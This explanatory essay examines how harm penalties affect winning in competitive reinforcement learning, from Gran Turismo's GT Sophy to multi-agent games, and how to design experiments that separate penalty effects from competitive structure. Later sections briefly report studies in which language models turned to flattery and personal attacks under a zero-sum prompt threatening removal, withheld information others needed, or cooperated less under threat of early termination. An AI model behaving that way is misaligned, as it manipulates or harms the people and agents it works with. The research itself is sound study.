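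According to Sony AI, the blanket penalty no longer made the agent timid because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents. Skill matters because it lowers the expected penalty. Suppose an attempt to pass is worth 30 on average before any collision penalty, and a collision reduces the reward by 200. An agent that crashes in 20% of its attempts faces an expected penalty of 40, so it stays behind, while one that crashes in 5% faces an expected penalty of 10, so it tries to pass. A penalty that seems to make an agent uncompetitive early in training may therefore do much less damage later.

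### Two events against human drivers

At the first event, in July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in time trials, in which each car drives alone. Its best laps on the three tracks were 0.2 to 1.8 seconds faster than theirs. In the team races, where all eight cars shared the track, four copies of GT Sophy still lost to four leading Japanese players. The eight finishers scored 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the race at Sarthe counted double.

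GT Sophy won the rematch in October by a wide margin:

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy's points | 70 | 104 |
| Human drivers' points | 86 | 52 |
| Rulings on contact against GT Sophy | Two infractions and a warning | Two penalties at Sarthe |
| Rulings against the human drivers | One collision infraction | One penalty and two warnings at Sarthe |

GT Sophy's score rose by almost half without a clear increase in infractions. But the developers had enlarged its neural network, improved its training and its practice opponents, and made small changes to its rewards. The improvement therefore does not show what the collision penalties did, especially since both versions had them and no version without them raced against the human team.

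Much of the October margin came from speed. GT Sophy's team had qualified faster and started in first, third, fifth and seventh places. If every car had held its starting place in all three races, GT Sophy would still have won 88 to 68.

The race at Sarthe also showed that contact can hurt the agent. All eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, a tight sequence of bends, so some bumping is almost inevitable. For the first 2,100 metres, the developers used a separate policy that had learned to start cleanly without losing too many places. The GT Sophy car that started at the front still collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, but it recovered and won the race.

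The developers saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time, time off the course and collisions. A committee then picked those that seemed both competitive and well behaved, and test drivers gave their opinions on the finalists. The low number of infractions therefore reflects this selection as well as the penalties.

### Removing the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties more directly with an ablation, which removes part of a system to find out what it does. They compared the full October reward with a version that lacked the any-collision penalty and another that lacked every collision penalty. Agents trained with each version raced in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. Each result is the average of ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. They don't state how many agents they trained with each version.

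The researchers recorded the team's score and its number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contact that stewards might penalise. A team scores 29 for taking the first four places and 10 for taking the last four, and 19.5 is a tie.

Removing penalties made the agents notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged both versions with penalties removed much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the penalties reduced harmful driving, because the versions differed only in their penalties.

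The effect on winning is less clear. Wurman and colleagues plot the team scores next to the collisions, but they don't print the values or discuss whether the scores rose or fell. Their text therefore supports the claim that the penalties made the agents less aggressive, but it doesn't show how many points the agents gained or lost as a result.

Any difference in score would also need careful interpretation, because the opponents had all trained with the full penalties. They had learned to avoid contact, and the aggressive cars had a good chance to exploit that caution. Stewards apparently did not penalise collisions during these races, since the experiment counted contact that might have drawn a penalty. An aggressive team could therefore have scored well here and still have lost a race where stewards penalised collisions.

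### The same penalties with different practice opponents

Changing the agents' training opponents affected both their scores and their collisions. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced the agents against the October GT Sophy at Sarthe. The standard group combined the game's built-in drivers with well-behaved agents from earlier experiments.

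| Practice opponents | Team score | Questionable collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved agents | Highest | Fewest |
| Built-in drivers only | Middling | Many |
| Agents prone to causing accidents | Not very competitive | More than with the standard group |

The built-in drivers were too alike to prepare an agent for other opponents, so agents that trained only against them misjudged other cars and hit them. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, whatever they did, so they kept away and lost places, but still did not have the best collision record.

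Practising only against copies of itself would have caused a similar problem for GT Sophy. A human driver may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent following closely will hit the car in front if it doesn't expect this. Such a collision is a mistake that gains the agent nothing. A heavier penalty could prevent it by making the agent keep a greater distance, but practice against more varied drivers can teach the agent to anticipate early braking while still following closely.

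### When too much contact counts as losing

Later studies in Gran Turismo 7, a newer version of the game, measure sportsmanship by the time a car spends in contact with other cars. Some also use this measure to decide which agents count as successful.

Lee and colleagues trained an agent that sees the road through a small camera image and has no access to the exact positions of other cars. It started last in a field of 20 and raced four laps against the game's built-in drivers. The researchers trained it three times for each of three tracks. From each run, they chose the saved policy with the largest winning margin among those with less contact time than the worst recorded for a human champion.

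The chosen agents won by larger margins than the champion on a street circuit in Tokyo and at Spa in Belgium. At Sarthe, the agent's margin was larger than the champion's in most of the champion's races. But over 500 races, the Sarthe agent spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the game, where small differences at the first corner can lead to very different races. A policy can therefore stay within the contact limit by luck during selection and exceed it later. GT Sophy had less contact at Sarthe, probably because it received precise information about the other cars. Better information can thus reduce collisions without a heavier penalty.

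In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write reward functions for an agent that should "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A second model compared videos and driving data from the trained agents and chose the best, and a person gave feedback on it before the next round. In the final evaluation, they applied a stricter rule and recorded an agent as finishing last if it spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track. They took the limits from the worst of five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy always passed.

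Ma and colleagues ran the full system ten times. All ten final agents stayed within the limits, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. Without human feedback, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits, and one beat GT Sophy. The average finishing place was also worse without feedback, but they think this was mainly because the agents broke the limits. The average therefore doesn't show how much slower these agents were on the track.

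Suppose one agent usually finishes first with 5 seconds of contact and another usually finishes third with 3 seconds. With a limit of 4 seconds, the first is recorded as last and the second as third. If a penalty made the first agent race like the second, its recorded result would improve from last to third, even though it had dropped two places on the track. A contact limit is reasonable for choosing an agent to race against people, but it makes the measure of winning depend partly on harm. To find out whether avoiding harm makes agents lose races, researchers need the finishing places without the limit.

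All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed either penalised collisions or rewarded avoiding them, so their experiment has no comparison without such a term. One follow-up test still suggests a trade-off between finishing position and avoiding collisions. They took the reward function from a poor run and adjusted its weights to match those of a successful one. The retrained agent finished higher but had more collisions.

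By then, GT Sophy's reward again included a rule for assigning fault. When the agent is at fault under this rule, it receives a penalty scaled by the squared difference in velocity. The developers also kept a fixed penalty for any collision, so the agent no longer goes unpenalised when the rule assigns fault wrongly.

### Learning how aggressive to be

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) learned the weights from comparisons between recorded races instead of setting them by hand. They ranked the driving in 118 pairs from aggressive to timid, based on collisions, overtaking and time off the track. They then used two learning methods, Soft-TAC and cross-entropy, to fit the overtaking and collision weights to these rankings, keeping the other weights fixed.

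| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | Near 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

The researchers trained six agents with each reward. Each agent raced three laps at Sarthe against 19 built-in drivers, starting from last place. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents had significantly more collisions than the default agents and left the track more often, but they did not finish significantly higher. Muslimani and colleagues point out that heavy contact can make the agent's own car spin and that leaving the track slows it down. With only six agents per reward, a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

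The timid Soft-TAC agents had fewer collisions than the default agents and finished in significantly worse places. They also received no reward for overtaking, so this comparison doesn't show whether the collision penalty made them finish lower. Comparing the two timid rewards is fairer, because neither rewards overtaking and they differ only in the collision weight, which is three times as high with Soft-TAC. The agents with the heavier penalty tended to have fewer collisions, try to overtake less often and finish lower, but the adjusted p-values were between 0.052 and 0.086, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

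This is some of the most direct evidence that a heavier collision penalty can make an agent lose places. But an agent with a reward for overtaking would have had more reason to keep attacking despite the penalty. The researchers also chose the saved policies that best showed each intended style, so the agents they tested may have been more extreme than a typical agent with the same reward.

### Rules against blocking

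A driver can also harm a rival without touching the other car. In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied penalties for illegal blocking. Each car plans by searching through possible sequences of moves for the one with the best outcome, and does not use reinforcement learning. A slower car, the defender, starts in front of a faster one, the attacker. Each car's score rises with its own progress and falls with the other's.

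Huang and colleagues tested two rules from human racing. The one-motion rule forbids the defender to move across and block a second time. The enough-space rule forbids the defender to cut in when a faster attacker is already passing along the edge of the track. A defender that takes the rule into account is penalised 15 for breaking it, which equals 15 metres of progress by the attacker. The table gives the averages on a straight road from 50 random starting positions. A negative lead means the defender stayed in front.

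| Who takes the rule into account | Attacker's lead, one-motion rule | Violation rate | Attacker's lead, enough-space rule | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither driver | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both drivers | 4.27 m | 0% | 1.46 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

Under the one-motion rule, the penalty makes the defender lose its lead only if the attacker knows the rule. An attacker that knows it can wait for the defender's one permitted block and then pass on the other side. Otherwise, the attacker expects another block and stays behind, so the defender loses nothing by obeying the rule. Under the enough-space rule, the penalty reduces the defender's lead even against an attacker that doesn't know the rule, because the attacker can benefit simply by staying in its lane.

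The violation rates also depend on the attacker. When neither driver considers the one-motion rule, the defender breaks it only 4% of the time, because the attacker gives up after the first block. The same unpenalised defender breaks it 94% of the time when an attacker that knows the rule tries the other side, so a low rate of harm can mean that no opponent has challenged the agent.

### What carries over to other contests

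Unlike the theft and sabotage in earlier examples, ramming puts the attacker's own car at risk. Stewards can also punish it by forcing the driver to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Suppose ramming a rival gains a driver 2 seconds but has a 10% chance of causing a spin that loses 10 seconds. On average, it gains 1 second. If stewards are also 50% likely to impose a penalty that loses the driver 3 seconds, ramming loses half a second on average. A training penalty that stops the driver from ramming then improves the driver's result, but without stewards it would make the driver a second slower on average.

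GT Sophy trained without stewards. The game detected when cars touched, but not whether the contact deserved punishment. The collision penalties used in training therefore partly substituted for the penalties that stewards would impose in the real event. In a contest where harming opponents helps an agent win and nobody punishes it, an agent that held back because of a harm penalty would not benefit from avoiding punishment.

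The penalties were also narrow, as they did not apply to overtaking or to some ways of obstructing an opponent. Wurman and colleagues observed GT Sophy blocking other cars and disrupting the slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance that helps a following car. It could defend its position in these ways and gain places through speed. An agent no faster than its rivals would have fewer ways to make up for the advantage it lost by avoiding contact.

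Sony AI worried that opponents might exploit the early GT Sophy agents' avoidance of contact by driving at them until they gave way. The October agent was much harder to force aside, but the any-collision penalty still gave it a reason to avoid crashes that another car was about to cause. The human drivers had only a few races to look for weaknesses, so a rival agent trained for thousands of races specifically to beat the October agent would better test whether opponents could exploit this.

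## Separating the effect of the penalty from the effect of the environment

When Sony AI gave GT Sophy different practice opponents and left its collision penalties alone, the number of collisions changed. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of a penalty therefore has to rule out confounds, which are other differences between the groups that could have produced the result by themselves. Competitive structure is an easy confound to overlook, because a small change to the scoring or to the rule for ending a game can alter it.

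### How competition becomes a confound

Suppose a developer trains agents in a tournament that rewards the highest scorer, and they often sabotage one another. She adds a harm penalty and, at the same time, starts rewarding each agent for its own points instead of its rank. The sabotage stops, but the new scoring alone could have stopped it, and the penalty may have had no effect.

Competitive structure determines how much an agent gains from harm, and therefore how much harm it does without a penalty. It also determines how much winning depends on harm, and therefore how much a restrained agent stands to lose. In some games, it prevents the penalty from having any effect. For example, in a zero-sum game, adding the rival's whole payoff to the agent's reward with a weight below 1 only rescales that reward.

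Training both groups in the same environment removes the confound, but the result may hold only in that environment. Mehta and Shah compared four penalty weights in a single lottery game, so their results cannot show what the same weights would do in a contest. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already warned that whether an added reward leads to cooperation may depend on the task and environment.

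It is sometimes unclear whether part of a reward belongs to the environment or to the penalty. Tampuu and colleagues describe their Pong experiments as a transition from competition to cooperation, so they treat the scorer's reward as part of the game. The same experiments can also be described as one competitive game with nine penalty weights. The agents learn the same thing under either description, because they receive only the training reward. But when the scorer's reward is −1, a player that scores loses a point of environment reward under the first description and gains one under the second.

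*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models n agents, each with an altruism level that sets how much the others' outcomes count in its reward. The game is zero-sum if every level is −1 and fully cooperative if every level is n − 1. An experimenter therefore has to define competitive structure by the environment reward, before adding any penalty. Otherwise, changing the penalty's weight would also count as changing the structure.

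### Harm can fall without a penalty

Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, trained two agents to survive in a room with a safe zone that shrank until it vanished. Agents lost health outside the zone, could pick up items that restored it, and could attack each other. None of them had a guilt term. Fanti varied the rewards and the rule for ending an episode:

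| | "Low" competitiveness | "Medium" | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step while alive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward per step while dead | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for a kill | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reward for dying | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Episode ends when | Both are dead | One is left | One is left |
| Kills late in training | Most, but below 1 per episode | Almost none | Close to 0, rising slowly |

Kills were most common under the "low" scheme, although the labels would lead us to expect them to increase from left to right. The rule for ending an episode probably explains this. Under the "medium" scheme, a kill ended the episode and with it the killer's reward of 1 per step. An agent that killed its opponent with 400 steps left would have given up 400 points to finish 1 point ahead. Both agents therefore earned more from a longer episode, and they learned to stop attacking when the other was in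 range. Under the "low" scheme, the killer went on collecting points, so it gave up no reward by killing. Those agents didn't seek each other out but almost always attacked an opponent within reach.

The "high" scheme also gave agents a reason to avoid fights. In an even fight, an agent was as likely to lose 100 points as to gain them, and the fight ended the episode. This version also had boxes in the room, so the closest comparison is between the "low" and "medium" schemes without boxes. If Fanti had added a guilt term while switching from one to the other, the guilt term would have seemed to stop the killing.

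The number of players can also change how much harm agents do. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest without exchanging rewards. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the patches bare and the total reward collapsed. An agent always gets the whole benefit of the apple it picks, but in a larger group it bears less of the future loss. Four agents trained with a guilt penalty might therefore show more restraint than seven trained without one, even if the penalty had no effect.

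Language models respond to competitive framing without any additional training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four models debate under either ordinary instructions or a prompt describing a zero-sum game with one winner, in which losers would be removed from the platform. Another model scored the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. With the competitive prompt, the combined score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on search questions with a correct answer. The prompt combined a single prize with a threat, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

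Feedback changed the debaters' behaviour too. A fair judge, which commented on the quality of the essays, lowered the score from 1.18 to 0.71 and also lowered accuracy on the search questions. A biased judge, which favoured certain debaters whatever they wrote, reduced inflammatory language and attacks but greatly increased flattery. A researcher who introduced a fair judge together with a harm penalty could therefore attribute both the better behaviour and the loss of accuracy to the penalty, when the judge had caused them.

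Reinforcement learning itself can make models more harmful. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), standard multi-agent training made language models opportunistic, although they had tended to cooperate beforehand. Comparing a penalised model with the same model before training would therefore mix the effects of the penalty and the training. The right comparison is with a model trained for just as long without the penalty (w = 0).

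An experimenter can't calculate how much harm a language model will do from the payoffs alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models on tasks in which they needed information from one another. The models were instructed to maximise the group's revenue, and sending information didn't affect the sender's own payoff, yet some models withheld information that others needed.

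### When a steady win rate means little

Symmetric self-play fixes the win rate at one half, so it cannot show whether a penalty makes an agent lose more often. A similar problem arises when the opponents are different agents with the same penalty, because the penalty discourages them from harmful play too.

Playing with copies can also hide whether an agent responds to risk or follows a fixed rule. In the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players pay into a shared pool over several rounds, and if the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with some probability. In a group of copies, both kinds of agent can produce the same pattern of payments. The experimenters therefore also used scripted partners, some of whom made every contribution a loss. The best response to those partners was to pay nothing, but no model did, and two kept paying after the outcome was settled.

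A penalty can also appear not to reduce winning because harm never helped agents win. A low rate of harm without the penalty (w = 0) is a sign of this, but a high rate doesn't show that harm helps, because agents may cause harm incidentally. The experimenter can check by disabling the harmful action and retraining an agent without the penalty. If the agent wins as often as before, harm was not helping it win.

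Sometimes the measure of success already includes harm. The contact limits in some of the Gran Turismo experiments can improve the recorded result of an agent that has become slower but cleaner. In other environments, better behavior can lower the recorded result. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, put nine language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a public goods game, where players contribute to a fund that grows and is then divided equally. Some prompts framed the choice as a moral one, such as whether to respect or violate users' privacy. With those prompts, all nine models cooperated more and had lower payoffs. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, while its payoff score fell from 79.8% to 32.3%.

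The cooperation rates and payoff scores are nearly the same result reported twice. The payoff score compares what a model earned in each round with the most and least it could have earned against the same move by its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector therefore always scores 1 and a cooperator 0. The public goods game works in the same way, because every contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff in proportion. The payoff score is therefore 1 minus the cooperation rate, and the two published figures for each model add up to between 98% and 101%. Cooperation lowered the models' payoffs because the games' rules guaranteed it would. The score also ignores any later reward for cooperating with an opponent that reciprocates.

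### One game in three versions

A crossed design avoids most of these problems. The experimenter trains agents at every combination of penalty weight and competitive structure, then tests them all against opponents without a penalty. A simple invented game shows what to expect.

Two players race to collect 40 coins, worth 1 point each. Each then has one chance to steal 4 points from the other, without knowing whether the other will steal. There are three versions:

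- In the zero-sum version, the thief keeps all 4 points. The players' total is always 40, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant.
- In the mixed-motive version, the thief keeps 2 points and the other 2 are lost. Two thieves each end up 2 points worse off than if neither had stolen.
- In the relative-scoring version, theft works as in the mixed-motive version, but each player's reward is its lead over the other.

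In all three versions, the penalty is w for each point that the rival loses to theft. The test opponent has no penalty and always steals, since stealing raises its reward whatever the other player does. Suppose that it is as good at collecting coins as the agent, and that their difference in coins follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If agents learn the best policy, the design should give these results:

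| Version | Change in training reward from stealing | w = 0 | w = 0.75 | w = 1.25 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 4 − 4w | Steals, wins 50% | Steals, wins 50% | Doesn't steal, wins 21% | Doesn't steal, wins 21% |
| Mixed-motive | 2 − 4w | Steals, wins 50% | Doesn't steal, wins 27% | Doesn't steal, wins 27% | Doesn't steal, wins 27% |
| Relative scoring | 6 − 4w | Steals, wins 50% | Steals, wins 50% | Steals, wins 50% | Doesn't steal, wins 27% |

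An agent that doesn't steal needs a lead of more than 8 coins to win the zero-sum version and more than 6 to win the others. At w = 0.75, a researcher who used only the relative-scoring version would conclude that the penalty does nothing, while one who used only the mixed-motive version would conclude that it stops theft and nearly halves the win rate. An average over the three versions would not accurately describe any of them.

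The relevant measure is the interaction, the difference in the penalty's effect between versions. At w = 0.75, the penalty lowers the win rate by 23 percentage points in the mixed-motive version and by 0 in the zero-sum version, so the interaction is 23 points. At w = 2, agents have stopped stealing in every version, so testing only this weight would not reveal that the threshold for stopping differs between versions.

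Testing against penalised opponents as well would show how much the results depend on the opponent. In the mixed-motive version at w = 0.75, two penalised agents never steal. Each wins half the time and earns 2 points more than it would if both stole, but against the thief, the penalised agent earns 2 points less than it would by stealing.

### Matching the versions

The versions should offer the same opportunities for harm. Here each player gets one chance to steal per game, and a theft always takes 4 points from the victim. In a game that unfolds over time, agents' earlier actions affect their later opportunities. A racing agent that drops to last place will rarely hit anyone because nobody is nearby. Experimenters should therefore report harm per opportunity as well as harm per game.

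The rewards also differ in size (a theft is worth 4, 2 or 6 to an unpenalised agent), which may affect how quickly agents learn. Experimenters can rescale the rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that multiplying all of a game's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change its self-interest level. A harm penalty likewise keeps its threshold if the experimenter rescales the measured harm along with the rewards.

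The penalty weights should include values above and below the threshold in each version of the environment. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives separate thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken, using a reward that adds the logarithms of the players' payoffs.

Two extra groups would help explain a loss of wins. One consists of unpenalised agents that can't steal. In the mixed-motive version they should win 27% of their games, so if penalised agents win only 20%, the penalty has lost them more games than giving up theft would. It may have made them play the coin race badly, for example. The other group plays a version in which the thief loses 1 point for stealing and the 4 points it takes are destroyed. A selfish agent gains nothing from this, so thefts at w = 0 would be mistakes or a sign of spite.

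Experimenters should report the environment reward of each agent, because a group total can hide which agents get less reward when the group cooperates. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) compares several rewards in one resource-collection task. Sharing all rewards produced the highest total, but one agent ended up always collecting the least valuable resource. A penalty for requesting too many resources gave results between those of shared and independent rewards.

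### How many games and training runs?

A small experiment can easily miss a real drop in win rate. Suppose unpenalised agents win 50% of 500 games and penalised agents win 48% of another 500. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 4, so the penalty could be harmless or quite damaging.

The estimates for Clean Up in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* show the same difficulty. The best average total reward was 4,613. When agents kept 22% of their own reward, the average was 4,289, which is 7% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Each setting had only five runs, and their totals varied widely. Using a significance test was reasonable for locating a threshold, but a non-significant result like this one would be weak evidence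 that a penalty had no effect on performance.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the penalised agents' win rate did not fall by more than an acceptable amount. The researcher chooses that amount before the experiment, say 2 percentage points. The agents pass only if the whole confidence interval for the change in win rate lies above −2. In the example with 500 games, they would fail.

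Detecting a fall from 50% to 48% takes many games. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

A non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points needs about the same number if the penalty makes no difference. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple that number.

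This calculation treats every game as independent, which isn't true of games played by the same trained agent. Two training runs with the same reward can produce agents of different strength, because they start from different random numbers. Suppose the true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two agents trained with the same reward would then differ by at least 2 points about 64% of the time. Playing 9,800 games with each would measure the gap accurately, but the experimenter still couldn't tell whether the penalty had caused it.

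Training runs are therefore the independent units. With the same variation of 3 points, an experimenter would need about 36 runs per group to detect a difference of 2 points, even if each agent played enough games to measure its win rate exactly. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about seven. Measuring an interaction takes twice as many runs per group as measuring a simple difference of the same size, because it combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. Many of the experiments described so far used ten runs or fewer per condition, so they could have detected only large effects.

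### The nearest experiments

No published study seems to have tested a range of penalty weights across versions of one game that differ only in competitive structure. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) come fairly close in *Melting Pot 2.0*. They trained selfish agents and prosocial agents, which shared all their rewards, in more than 50 games, including zero-sum, mixed-motive and cooperative ones. They then tested these agents alongside others not encountered in training.

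Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones, but they did better in several social dilemmas. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than at random. They also did best in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Commons Harvest. One would expect this pattern if the effect of caring about others depends on the game.

Yet the games also differ in their maps, skills and numbers of players, so the pattern can't be attributed to competitive structure alone. Agents gave others' rewards either no weight or the same weight as their own. In a zero-sum game, equal weighting leaves a prosocial agent with no reward signal to learn from. Agapiou and colleagues point out that even in other games, a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, and some agents become lazy. A low score may therefore reflect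 poor learning as much as restraint.

Each kind of agent had three training runs per game, and the main comparison uses the trained agents' own scores. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the rewards of the unfamiliar players, which would show whether the trained agents harmed them. The scores also need careful interpretation because they are scaled from the worst agent's result to the best agent's. In Coins, an agent that moved at random did so badly that all the trained agents appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

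Backmann and colleagues tested every combination of two games, four framings, two fixed opponents, and the presence or absence of a threat to end the game early if the model earned too little. They ran each of the 32 combinations five times. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less under the threat of an early end. But both games are mixed-motive, and the study used moral stories in prompts rather than penalties in the reward.

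The stories also differed in more than their moral content. For most models, cooperation was highest when they had signed a contract with a business partner and lowest when they were competing with a rival over users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players may explain this. If so, the effect of the moral framing is confounded with the effect of that relationship.

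For trained agents, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* proposes making resources scarcer or adding a way to punish others, then measuring how the self-interest level changes, as a next step. This would vary both the environment and the weight on others within a single game, but the experimenter would still have to test the agents against selfish opponents to find out whether they win less often.
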